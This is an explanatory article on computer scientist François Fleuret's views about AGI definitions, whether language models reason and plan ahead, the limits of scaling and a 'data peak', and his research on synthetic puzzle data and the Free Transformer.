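# François Fleuret's views on AGI definitions and timelines

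## Who François Fleuret is and what "AGI" can mean

François Fleuret (born 1972) is a computer scientist who holds the chair of machine learning at the University of Geneva and works as a research scientist at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory. He speaks about AI to specialists and the general public, and much of what he says bears on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine with broad ability at or above the human level. He addresses three questions: what would count as AGI, whether larger language models (the text-generating programs behind services like ChatGPT) will reach it, and how soon it might arrive. He is most explicit about the second. In his main talks and interviews from 2021 to 2026, he does not formally define AGI or give a date for its arrival.

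Fleuret trained as a mathematician and received his doctorate in Paris in 2000 with a thesis on face detection. After research posts in Chicago, in France and at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, he led the machine learning group at Idiap, a Swiss research institute, from 2007 to 2020. He then moved to Geneva. According to his curriculum vitae, he has combined his professorship with a post in FAIR's Core Learning and Reasoning team since November 2024. In September 2026 his home page still listed both jobs, along with Neural Concept, a company he co-founded that sells deep learning software for engineering design.

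Many people know Fleuret through his teaching. His deep learning course began at Idiap in 2018, ran at EPFL until 2022 and continues in Geneva. All 1,107 slides and the recorded lectures are free on the course page. His short textbook, *The Little Book of Deep Learning*, is a free file formatted for phone screens. Readers had downloaded it more than 600,000 times by July 2024, according to his *Biography*.

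### The record of his views

A search for "François" and "AGI" will mostly return results about François Chollet, a different person who wrote the Keras programming library and has his own well-known definition of intelligence.

Fleuret's own record is scattered and includes slides from talks to lay audiences and to researchers, among them a 2026 talk at Idiap. He took part in a public debate in Lausanne in 2015 on whether humans are machine or spirit, and gave members of the Swiss parliament an introductory course on AI in 2021. His slides are good evidence of his wording and the date but give little evidence of his reasons, because he puts the conclusion on the screen and gives the argument aloud. A reader who has only the slides can't always tell whether he was defending a claim or questioning it.

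In press and radio interviews, he explains himself at more length, but a journalist chose the questions and cut the answers, and the headline is rarely his. Interviews are still the best place to see him revise an opinion, as he did about ChatGPT. His posts on X, and on a Bluesky account he uses less, are dated and in his own words. But they are short, and many posts on such sites are jokes or replies that make little sense without the message they answer. A post can show what he thought that day, but showing that he held the view for longer takes a talk or an interview on the same point. The textbook is his most careful writing, but it explains how things work and contains few forecasts.

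### How a language model works

Most of Fleuret's claims about the limits of AI are about language models, and they are hard to judge without knowing what a language model does. The explanation in Fleuret's *The Little Book of Deep Learning* can be summarized in four steps.

Given the opening words "The capital of Japan is", a separate program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common method builds that vocabulary by repeatedly merging groups of characters, so that frequent long fragments get their own tokens.

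Second, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. Softmax takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of all the exponentials, so every probability is positive and together they add up to one. "Tokyo" might get 0.9, "the" might get 0.02, and the thousands of other tokens would together get the remaining 0.08.

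Third, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Fourth, it adds that token to the end of the text and starts again with the longer text. Researchers call such a model autoregressive because each token depends on all the ones before it.

Writing a whole essay one token at a time may look like a crude shortcut. Mathematically it loses nothing, because of the chain rule of probability:

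P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The left side is the probability of a complete sequence of n tokens. Each factor on the right is the probability of one token given its predecessors, which the model estimates. The rule holds for sequences of any kind. If the estimates were perfect, the sampled text would have the same statistics as real text, but how good the estimates can get is an open question.

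Training is what makes them good. A model contains adjustable numbers called parameters, from a hundred million to hundreds of billions of them in the language models that Fleuret's book covers, and they start at random values. The training program feeds the model real text and checks, at every position, how much probability the model gave to the token that in fact came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 pays about 0.7; one that gave it 0.01 pays about 4.6. The average penalty is the loss, and training consists of making it smaller:

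new w = old w − η × ∇L(w)

Here w stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, and ∇L for the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program moves the parameters in the opposite direction. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working from the model's last layer back to its first. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. If it is too small, training is slow, and if it is too large, the parameters jump around a good solution without settling. The program repeats this on one small batch of text after another, typically for several million steps.

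Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the right answer. Developers could therefore train on much of the internet, and how far the method can go depends partly on how much human writing there is.

After this process, a model continues any text in the style of novels, encyclopedias or forum posts, which is not what most users want. Developers therefore train it further, which is called fine-tuning. People write good answers and rate the model's own, a second network learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the language model to favour answers with high predicted ratings. Since Fleuret's 2024 edition, developers have added a lot of training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, so a 2026 model has learned from its own successes and failures as well as from human text.

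### Four ways to define AGI

In November 2026 a mathematician working with the AI model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took it as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. His former colleague Yann LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is a funny sort of superintelligence. The journalist Lisa Imperatrice reported the exchange in *La superintelligence est en train d’arriver* (2026). Superintelligence normally means ability well beyond the human level, which is a higher bar than AGI, but people argue about AGI in the same way, by looking at different abilities. Fleuret has not committed himself to a definition of AGI, and the proof would count differently under the main candidates.

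The most detailed one takes an educated human as its yardstick. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AI to match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. Their list of skills comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test results by working out which abilities vary together. It yields ten domains worth ten points each, and 100 points means AGI. Testers adapt the kinds of task that psychologists set for people. Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models:

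| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

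Both models are now old, so the numbers help show how the measure behaves but aren't useful for judging today's AI. The total more than doubled in two years, but none of the gain came from memory storage, memory retrieval or speed.

The Riemann proof would add nothing on this measure, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics. The mathematics domain covers only what an educated adult can do, up to calculus. LeCun's complaint about driving would also count for little, since Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave out motor skills. They also leave out economic value, whereas one of OpenAI's definitions of AGI is systems that beat humans at most economically valuable work.

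Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, questions the equal weights, asking whether a system that can't retain anything new from one session to the next deserves credit towards general intelligence for being fast. A system with perfect marks elsewhere but no ability to store memories would score 90, still short of the 100 that Hendrycks and colleagues require for AGI. So the objection doesn't affect their threshold, but it does count against reading the score as a distance, as though GPT-5 had been 57% of the way to AGI. The remaining points could be the hardest to gain, or need a different kind of system. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform well when prompted.

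In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed six levels of AI performance instead of a single threshold for AGI: "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman". They defined the middle levels by comparison with skilled adults. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert system reaches the 90th percentile and a virtuoso the 99th. They graded generality separately, so a chess program can be both superhuman and narrow. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, they considered what a system can do, not how it does it. The Riemann proof would be evidence of very high performance in mathematics but almost no evidence of generality. The weak point is the word "general", because Morris and her colleagues left the choice of required tasks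 to later work.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew, how much experience it needed and how much the new tasks differ from the old ones. He argued that skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. He and others have since released harder versions. On Chollet's view, nobody can judge how much intelligence the Riemann proof shows without knowing how much training and searching went into it.

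Fleuret's own research is close to this approach. He names sample efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from a given number of examples, as a particular focus. In 2011 he published a study with Donald Geman, his former thesis supervisor, and others that compared how many examples people and programs needed to learn to sort images into two categories based on how the parts of each image were arranged. This work makes it unsurprising if he asks how a model learned something as well as whether it can do it, though it would be a stretch to read a definition of AGI into his research.

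LeCun, who joined Meta in 2013 and founded the laboratory where Fleuret now works, rejects the term "AGI". Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025) reported that he told staff in November 2025 that he would leave at the end of the year to start a company. LeCun argues that human intelligence is specialised, so "general" describes nothing that exists. His example is the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each fibre is either on or off, there are 2 to the power of 2^1,000,000 ways to sort all possible signals into "yes" and "no", and a brain could learn only a vanishingly small share of them. In his view, people think their intelligence is general because they never notice the problems they cannot conceive of. He prefers to speak of human-level AI. He sets no score or pass mark for it, but gives everyday comparisons, such as a teenager learning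 to drive in about twenty hours of practice.

The arithmetic is right, but few people who say "AGI" mean a machine that could learn every conceivable function, and Hendrycks and colleagues certainly don't. To that extent LeCun is arguing about a word. His point is a stronger objection to timelines. If human ability is one particular bundle of strengths, a machine can surpass people in mathematics years before it surpasses them at driving, and there may be no single day on which AGI arrives. The policy researcher Helen Toner reaches much the same conclusion from the number of competing definitions, and expects AGI to look in hindsight like "a fuzzy cloud" with no specific milestone in it. A forecaster who agrees with either of them can still predict when machines will gain a particular ability, such as driving or independent research, without having a date for AGI.

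## What he says language models understand

In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Fleuret gave a talk with a part titled "AI does not 'understand' reality". A year later he told an interviewer that it was getting difficult to say ChatGPT had no capacity for reasoning. This change matters to the question of AGI because a machine that only repeats what it has read would fail most definitions of general intelligence.

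### The 2022 argument from short rules

In *Reality, Truth, and Artificial Intelligence*, Fleuret explains learning with the example of predicting a patient's blood pressure from their age. The developer picks a family of candidate rules, such as straight lines or polynomial curves, and training selects the one that best fits the known patients. A polynomial with enough terms can pass through every data point and still be badly wrong about a new patient, because it swings between the points. A good fit to the known patients is therefore a poor reason to trust a rule on new ones.

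Fleuret's remedy is the principle of the medieval philosopher William of Occam, that one should not multiply entities unnecessarily. In the slides it takes a mathematical form: given a set of hypotheses and a language for describing them, a rule with a short description generalises better. Learning theory has a standard formula for this. Suppose a rule takes L bits to write down, in a language where no description is the beginning of another, and there are N independent examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the language satisfies

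true error ≤ error on the examples + √((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule of 100 bits will do at most about 6 percentage points worse on new cases than on the examples. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the guarantee is 59 points, which is almost worthless. There are vastly more long rules than short ones, so it is much more likely that one of the long ones fits the examples by luck.

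Developers apply the principle by giving a network the right "inductive bias", a built-in preference for some kinds of rule over others. Fleuret says that even then, a trained network does not compute from a "concise understanding". His example is aerodynamics, where an engineer can reason from a few equations of fluid motion. A network instead learns from many example shapes and predicts how a new one will behave without deriving anything from those equations. His company sells such tools to engineers, so he can hardly have meant that they are useless.

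The argument has a gap. A network's parameters take a huge number of bits to write down, but what the network computes may have a much shorter description that nobody has found. This is hard to rule out if people can't read most of the computation, and Fleuret's own later slides suggest that they can't. In *Intelligence Artificielle*, a talk from January 2023, he calls the working of a trained model only "very partially" understandable, and he repeats the sentence word for word in *Intelligence Artificielle, entre promesses et enjeux* in 2024.

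The 2022 talk also had a slide of results from PaLM, a large language model from Google. In one, a man called Trevor has driven to see "the mountain with all of the heads on it", and PaLM has to name the capital of the state directly to the east. PaLM identified the mountain as Mount Rushmore, in South Dakota, then named Minnesota as the state to the east and St. Paul as its capital. Google's researchers had written the question themselves, so PaLM could not simply have copied the answer from a web page. Fleuret showed this result under the heading "AI masquerades as a human". Computer-made paintings appear under the same heading, so he may only have meant that people would mistake such a program for a person. But he used the same sort of evidence in 2023 to argue that these models do reason.

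### "Without a plan"

Fleuret went further in *Il faut qu'on parle de ChatGPT*, a January 2023 opinion piece in the Swiss newspaper Le Temps. He wrote that a language model just produces one word after another, each statistically consistent with the ones before it, with no preset goal or plan. He said that its only mental state is the text it has written so far, that it has no hidden thoughts, and that the true things it often writes are a side effect of imitation.

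In the same article, he points out that predicting the next word well takes knowledge of grammar, geography, physics and even psychology, for example to continue "Since she had got a bad mark, Sophie was...". He ends by warning against pretending that some kinds of information processing are closed to machines. So he wasn't calling the models ignorant, and he presented his claim about planning as a limit on one kind of program, not on AI in general.

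The part of the claim about memory holds up better than the part about planning. The text is a basic language model's only memory in the sense that the model restarts from the text at every step and can compute again from it anything it computed earlier. But the model could still have a plan. It carries out billions of operations before producing each word, and some of them could settle where the sentence is going. At the next step, it could work out the same plan again.

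Fleuret came to a similar view within months. In "Le robot qui valait un milliard de singes", an interview in the July–August 2023 issue of the French-language magazine *Nota*, he brought up the article himself and said he had reconsidered. His own experiments had shown that, to produce the next word, such a program anticipates in its calculations the words after it. Its training rewards only the prediction of the next word, but an efficient way of predicting it turned out to involve "thinking" further ahead (the quotation marks are in the interview). He contrasted this with the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose designers explicitly built it to explore possible futures, while nobody had built anything like that into ChatGPT.

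He did not tell the magazine what the experiments were. Fleuret's public code site lists a small GPT-style model trained to find shortest paths and a collection of prompts for testing language models. Ethan Smith, a programmer, says Fleuret's posts about solving mazes with neural networks inspired his own maze solver. Mazes would suit the question well because the correct first step depends on the whole route, so a program that looks only one step ahead will often take a wrong turn. But nothing on the list connects these projects to the retraction. The experiments explain why he changed his mind, but without a published method they are weak evidence.

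His position at the time was also less settled than the interview suggests. In *Strange Minds*, a note dated 2 July, Fleuret (2023) asks whether a model already has "a rough draft" of what will follow when it writes the first word, and he gives no answer. The note and the interview are compatible if he thought the models anticipated a few words but was unsure whether they anticipated whole answers.

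### Bruixes, blozufs and flurbs

In the interview, Fleuret also gives perhaps his best-known argument that ChatGPT can reason. He had been inventing words so that ChatGPT could not find a ready-made answer. In one puzzle, bruixes hunt and eat blozufs. Flurbs are bigger than bruixes and can easily kill them when angry, but don't particularly hunt them. The question is why blozufs often stay close to herds of flurbs.

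ChatGPT replied that it had no data on these fictional animals, but that the blozufs might be using the flurbs as protection, because predators such as the bruixes would be less of a threat near flurbs. Reaching this answer requires combining two facts (bruixes endanger blozufs, flurbs endanger bruixes) with a third that the puzzle never states, that bruixes keep away from animals that can kill them. It also requires assuming that flurbs leave blozufs alone. Fleuret concluded that examples like this make it difficult to maintain that the program has no ability to reason.

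The odd vocabulary does real work in this test. If he had asked why small fish swim near large ones, the model could have completed a sentence it had met many times in training. No text about blozufs existed, so it had to get their place in the story from the puzzle. ("Bruixes" happens to be Catalan for "witches", which is no help with the answer.)

However, the puzzle's invented words don't make the problem new. Weak animals that shelter beside strong ones are common in nature writing, and a model could match the puzzle to that pattern and swap in the names. Many people would call that reasoning by analogy, but it's a lesser ability than working out a situation unlike any in the training data. The question also supplies much of the answer by stating that the blozufs stay near the flurbs and implying that there is a reason. And because the model picks its words partly at random, one good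 answer doesn't show how often it would succeed. A better test would change one fact so that the familiar story leads to the wrong answer, for example by making flurbs eat blozufs too, and would run dozens of such variants.

*Strange Minds* describes both successes and failures of GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT at the time. GPT-4 correctly answered that a fragile glass on a table with legs of crystallised sugar would fall if it rained, and that Sophie is taller than Louis if she is taller than Denise and Denise is taller than Louis. But when asked to line up three apples and two oranges with no two identical fruits side by side, it gave the one correct order and then a second that ended in two apples. When asked how many times a line crosses two circles, one within the other, if it passes through a point inside both, it answered two. The correct answer is four, because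 the line crosses each circle twice. Fleuret attributed these errors to the model never having had a physical existence, and to writers leaving out the most obvious facts about the world.

He explained the successes by saying that, during training, identifying general rules had been more efficient than memorising individual cases. This doesn't fit well with his 2022 talk, in which he said that networks should have short rules but lacked this "concise understanding". In his later account, the pressure to be efficient had produced at least some general rules. He called the result "proto-reasoning" and found it as hard to picture as the mind of an insect or a goldfish.

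As a second example of an unexpected ability, Fleuret told Nota that OpenAI fine-tuned ChatGPT with human feedback that was nearly all in English, yet the program also became more helpful in French and Chinese. He called this an emergent property, meaning an ability that appears without direct training. The transfer suggests that what the model learned about good answers did not depend entirely on English words. This alone is weak evidence of reasoning, though, because what carried over was largely a way of answering.

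In 2023, Fleuret claimed that a model could reason about what the user gave it but was unreliable about facts about the world. He said ChatGPT names the capital of France correctly in the way that a child who had only ever studied French might say that two plus two equals four, having heard the sentence in class. He also compared such programs to con artists who imitate experts.

### Later evidence on planning

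*Anticipation in LLMs* argues that people usually have a rough idea of what they want to say before they start a sentence, so a program that predicts their words well may need to anticipate where the sentence is going. Researchers can test whether models do this by examining their internal workings.

*Future Lens* (2023) tested whether later words could be read from a single hidden state, the list of numbers that a model computes at one position in a text. At some layers of GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, researchers could reproduce the model's predictions of later tokens with more than 48% accuracy. This partly supports Fleuret's revised claim. However, some later tokens are easy to guess, such as the rest of a familiar name, and a hidden state may contain information about a coming word without the model having prepared it for later use.

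Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to separate these possibilities in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead For Future Tokens?* A model might compute something useless for the current word because it will help with a later one, which they call pre-caching. Or whatever helps with the current word might happen to help later as well. They trained models in a way that removed any reward for preparing ahead and looked at how much worse the predictions became. They found clear evidence of pre-caching on an artificial task designed to require it. On ordinary text, the second explanation fitted better, although pre-caching increased with model size.

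Other people concluded from the models' behaviour that they couldn't plan. In *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters*, the computer scientist Cal Newport describes asking GPT-4 for a poem whose last line was its first line reversed. GPT-4 opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", which forced it to end with the nonsensical "Crowd the across voice his heard I". It also did badly at stacking blocks and at the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. These tasks are harder than anything Fleuret claimed the models could do, because the writer has to test an opening against a distant ending and discard it if it doesn't work. GPT-4 normally committed to each word as it wrote it. Current models can try an opening and discard it in the long working notes they write before answering, so Newport's examples are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

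The most direct test came in March 2025 from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and his colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They expected it to improvise until the end of the line and only then look for a rhyme. To check, they trained a second, more readable network to imitate Claude's internal computation. This network breaks the computation into "features", many of which correspond to a recognisable word or idea, and shows which features strengthen which others.

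The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which no longer rhymed. Changing the planned word also changed the words leading up to it, so the plan was helping to determine what Claude wrote.

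This is much better evidence than a conversation with ChatGPT, and it goes against what Fleuret wrote in January 2023. It shows that a next-word predictor can plan, but not how often it does. Planning is unusually useful for rhyming, and planning one line is far from planning an essay. The readable network also only approximates Claude, and Anthropic reported that its method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

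The same research supports his point about languages. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They found that many of the same features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages, while separate features handled the language of the reply. The larger of two models they compared shared more of its features across languages.

### What this implies for AGI

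Fleuret comes closest to defining AGI in a side panel of the Nota interview. Explaining why some people regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival, he mentions the worry that programs might gain autonomy and reach an intelligence "called 'general'" or "of human level". He uses the two terms as equivalents, but he is describing other people's fears in their own vocabulary, so it would be wrong to quote this as his definition. It does show which meaning he expected a general reader to recognise.

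Elsewhere in the interview, he was openly unsure about intelligence. He said that at every advance in the field, people have announced that this time it is intelligence in the full sense of the word, and that the excitement among specialists made him half wonder about a collective delusion. He asked, "Are we there?" and answered only that there really are emergent properties.

His puzzles still imply that a system should be able to reason about material it has not seen before. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for reasoning on new problems, whereas Fleuret credited the same model with proto-reasoning. Both can be right, because he was looking for any sign of the ability, while they were measuring it against that of an educated adult.

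Fleuret uses invented words to rule out answers from memory, so how a system reaches its answer matters in his test, whereas it doesn't affect Google DeepMind's performance levels. This puts him closest to Chollet. But Chollet's grid puzzles are a stricter test, because the solver has to discover the rule, while the blozuf puzzle states nearly all the relevant facts in plain language. Fleuret also didn't try to measure how much training had gone into the answer.

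In 2024 Fleuret still treated performance on unfamiliar material as work to be done. The closing slide of his talk that year lists models of causality and the handling of "out-of-distribution" situations, those unlike the training data, among likely future developments. An earlier slide shows a small model, GPT-2, following a pattern in its prompt. Given a few sentences labelled positive or negative, it labelled "frozen pizzas are awesome" positive and "frozen pizzas taste like cardboard" negative. The sentences were new, but the kind of judgement was very familiar, and a causal model would have to handle much less familiar ones.

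*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, repeats his objection to the word "general" and calls AGI, even in its most coherent form, a flawed description of where AI is heading. Fleuret's test withstands this criticism because a specialised system can also meet unfamiliar material within its speciality, but for the same reason, passing the test can't show that a system is general.

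Others have since answered yes to his question. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, covered in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks and two colleagues argue that, by reasonable standards and without bias in favour of humans, generally intelligent machines already exist. *Strange Minds* also warns against using humans as the model, but Fleuret draws a more cautious lesson from this. He writes that there is no reason to expect what we know about people to apply to these systems, and that anyone who needs a mental picture should imagine a shapeless creature from science fiction. GPT-4 understood why sugar legs fail in the rain but failed to arrange five pieces of fruit in a row, which a person with that understanding could almost certainly do.

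## Whether larger language models are enough

A model that makes mistakes like GPT-4's with the fruit might be too small, or it might have a problem that being larger wouldn't fix. Fleuret addressed this question most fully in *The Path to AI*, a 2026 talk at Idiap. He closed by praising large language models and listing what they still need, which did not include more parameters.

### The argument of the talk

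Most of the section headings in Fleuret's slides are claims that together outline his argument. He starts with "Cognition and learning can be engineered", which traces the history from a 1943 mathematical model of nerve cells to image-recognition networks whose layers imitate the visual cortex of cats.

Under "Stupid learning leads to smart models", Fleuret returns to his blood pressure example, then shows the code that trains a small image classifier. Nothing in the training loop is specific to images, and much the same loop trains a language model. Anything clever about the result must come from the data and the network's size and design.

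"Quantity has a quality of its own" deals with data and size. MNIST, a 1998 collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images, while LAION-5B, released in 2022, has 5.85 billion, nearly 100,000 times as many. Fleuret measures text in 250-page books. By that measure, a standard data set from 2013 contains 40 books and one from 2020 contains 12 million. He adds that a $1,500 graphics card performs about 35 trillion operations per second, and that the performance of large models follows "very regular scaling laws" as computation and data grow.

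Fleuret's heading on network design is "Optimizability trumps optimality". Deeper networks can do more, but for a long time they were very hard to train. Backpropagation multiplies the gradient by some factor at every layer. If that factor is 0.8, only about a hundred-thousandth of the gradient is left after 50 layers, so the early layers barely learn. Fleuret lists four remedies, including skip connections, which add a layer's result to its input and so give the gradient a direct path back through the network. All four were meant to make networks trainable rather than more capable, and trainability mattered more.

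Fleuret makes a similar point about attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer (the design behind nearly all language models) use information from anywhere in a text. His example is a long English sentence about an apple that someone has finally picked up. The last word of the French translation, "ramassée", needs a feminine ending to agree with "pomme", about fifteen words earlier. A network that processes only neighbouring words would miss this connection.

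After all this, "make it bigger" would be the natural conclusion. Fleuret instead ends with four points:

- Language models are "extraordinary general-purpose 'cognitive engines'" that suit modern hardware.
- Developers now concentrate on training them to reason and to act as agents.
- The "data peak" has probably passed, and synthetic data and self-play are "probably key" to further progress.
- Architectures lack "fundamental capabilities such as continuous and multi-modal reasoning".

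The last point is slightly at odds with the rest of the talk. If designs that are easy to train beat theoretically better ones, a new architecture with the missing capabilities will also have to be as easy to train as the transformer, and most proposed replacements have not been.

### Why a bigger model doesn't solve the data peak

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of scaling, recalls in Fortune (2025) that much of the enthusiasm for scaling came from a 2020 OpenAI paper, which found that error falls smoothly with model size, data and computation. A smooth law can still contain a limit, so regular scaling laws are compatible with a data peak. The following illustration is not Fleuret's.

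In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because real text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of having finite data. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and his colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, re-estimated the constants and got E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. With those values:

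| Training tokens (D) | Data term (B/D^b) | Lowest loss at any model size |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹² (1 trillion) | 0.085 | 1.902 |
| 10¹³ (10 trillion) | 0.037 | 1.854 |

If a developer with a trillion tokens of training data enlarges a model from 100 billion parameters to a trillion, the parameter term falls from 0.072 to 0.032. The data term stays at 0.085 however large the model gets, because it depends only on the amount of data. Halving it takes nearly seven times as much data.

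People may not have written that much. Pablo Villalobos, also of Epoch AI, discusses "peak data" in heise online's *AI training with synthetic data*. In 2024 he and his colleagues estimated the usable stock of public human text at roughly 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. At 300 trillion tokens the data term would be about 0.011, so a developer who already has 10 trillion could lower the loss by only about 0.026 more by using the rest. Fleuret's "probably passed" fits the early end of that range, though he gives no figures.

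The numbers in both rows of the table are extrapolations, because Hoffmann and his colleagues mostly trained models on less than half a trillion tokens. Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability, since a small drop in loss can come with a large gain on some task or with no gain. Marcus complained in a 2022 article, "Deep learning is hitting a wall", that the quantities that scaled so neatly did not measure comprehension.

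The constants also depend on the text, so better data could lower the curve, which is one way around the peak. According to Markus' Academy's *Parrots No More* (2025), the Princeton computer scientist Sanjeev Arora thinks that text written by another model can improve training data and that human data "need not be the gold standard". Companies already use such synthetic data. When Nature (2025) asked OpenAI about the shortage, a spokesperson said its sources included synthetic data and private data from partners.

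### Data without people

By default, a model learns nothing new from synthetic data it generated itself, as Fleuret explains in *Synthesis of Reasoning Examples as Social Competition*, slides that were online by September 2024. If a model has learned its training data properly, its output follows the same distribution, and the only novelty is random noise. Training on that noise repeatedly can make the model worse. Ilia Shumailov and his colleagues showed in 2024 that models trained on their predecessors' output gradually lose the rarer parts of the original data.

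Fleuret's proposed solution is to have models compete. He trained several small GPT-style models, each with 37 million parameters, on seven kinds of puzzle made of coloured 10 × 10 grids. Each puzzle, which closely resembles Chollet's, gives a grid before and after a change, then a third grid to which the model must apply the same change. After the models had learned these tasks to over 99% accuracy, they began generating new puzzles for one another.

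To invent a puzzle, a model generates an answer grid with a lot of randomness, then a question to fit that answer with little randomness. It then generates the answer again from the question. The result may lie slightly outside the training data but should still make sense. All N models then try to solve the puzzle, and Fleuret keeps it only if exactly N − 1 succeed. A puzzle has nothing new in it if every model solves it, and may be nonsense if none does. If only one model fails, the puzzle probably depends on an idea that the others have learned and that model hasn't.

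The models could add just enough noise to an old puzzle to make one of them fail, instead of inventing a new one. To prevent this, Fleuret made every task reversible and required the N − 1 models to solve each puzzle in both directions. He also proposed repeating each test and requiring those models to succeed every time and the remaining model to fail every time.

Some of the resulting puzzles are inventive. The models combined two tasks in one grid, added rectangles as distractions and extended a task about rectangles to irregular shapes. A replacement for human data would have to make models better at tasks outside the game, but Fleuret does not report that training on these puzzles did so. The game also lacks an independent check, like the rules that determine the winner in Go or a program that verifies a proof in formal mathematics. A puzzle counts as valid if nearly all the models agree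 on the answer, but models with the same training can share a mistake.

### What "continuous" might mean

Fleuret does not define "continuous reasoning" in the Idiap slides, but he probably means reasoning in continuous numbers instead of words. A model that writes out a chain of thought has to reduce its internal state, thousands of decimal numbers, to one token from a fixed vocabulary before it can continue. In slides for a talk on *The Free Transformer*, his research project, Fleuret lists reliance on "discrete tokens" as one of the limits of today's reasoning training.

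Colleagues of his at Meta had already tried removing that step. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* describes a model called Coconut, which feeds its last hidden state directly back as the next input. The rationale is that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text readable, while a few involve difficult decisions. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that Coconut almost always beat a version of GPT-2 trained to reason in words, though the two tied at 98.8% on one logic test. The version that reasoned in words did better at school arithmetic, and GPT-2 is a very small model by current standards.

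He might also have meant reasoning about things that vary continuously, such as movement, sound and video. This is plausible because he paired the term with "multi-modal", which refers to combining text with images or other kinds of input. A third possibility is reasoning that carries on without a break, but researchers usually call that "continual" learning or treat it as part of memory.

### The Free Transformer

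In *The Free Transformer* (2025), Fleuret tries to improve on an architecture limited by next-token prediction. He accepts that, by the chain rule, a model that predicts one token at a time can represent any distribution of texts, but he objects that the representation may be needlessly complicated.

Suppose someone tosses a coin Z, which comes up 0 or 1, and then writes it down again and again, each time getting it wrong with probability ε. For anyone who knows that Z is 1, the chance that the next symbol is a 1 is always 1 − ε. A model that sees only the symbols has to infer the coin from them. If k of the first t symbols are ones, the chance is

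[(1−ε)^(k+1) ε^(t−k) + ε^(k+1) (1−ε)^(t−k)] / [(1−ε)^k ε^(t−k) + ε^k (1−ε)^(t−k)]

With ε = 0.1 and the symbols 1, 1, 0, this comes to 0.82, compared with 0.9 for someone who knows the coin. Both numbers are correct given what each party knows, but one is much harder to compute.

His more natural example is a program that writes film reviews. An ordinary model generates a few words, estimates from them whether the review is positive or negative, and continues accordingly, with no separate step that sets this in advance. Fleuret argues that this wastes capacity and that a few bad tokens can make the whole text go wrong. He adds that it may be "a fundamental weakness when operating out of distribution", meaning on unfamiliar material, which his 2023 puzzles tried to test models on.

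Fleuret still accepts, as he conceded in 2023, that models anticipate later words. But the text so far determines how an ordinary model prepares for them, and the only real choices happen when the program draws a token.

The Free Transformer makes extra random choices, called latent variables. At each position, the program draws one of 65,536 values and feeds it into the middle layer of the network. The values have no meaning until the model learns a use for them. During training, an additional component called the encoder reads the complete text and picks values that help to predict it, such as one that means "negative review". The encoder could simply encode the whole text in these values, so the training penalises it for sending more than a set number of bits per token. When the trained model writes new text, the program draws the values at random and doesn't use the encoder.

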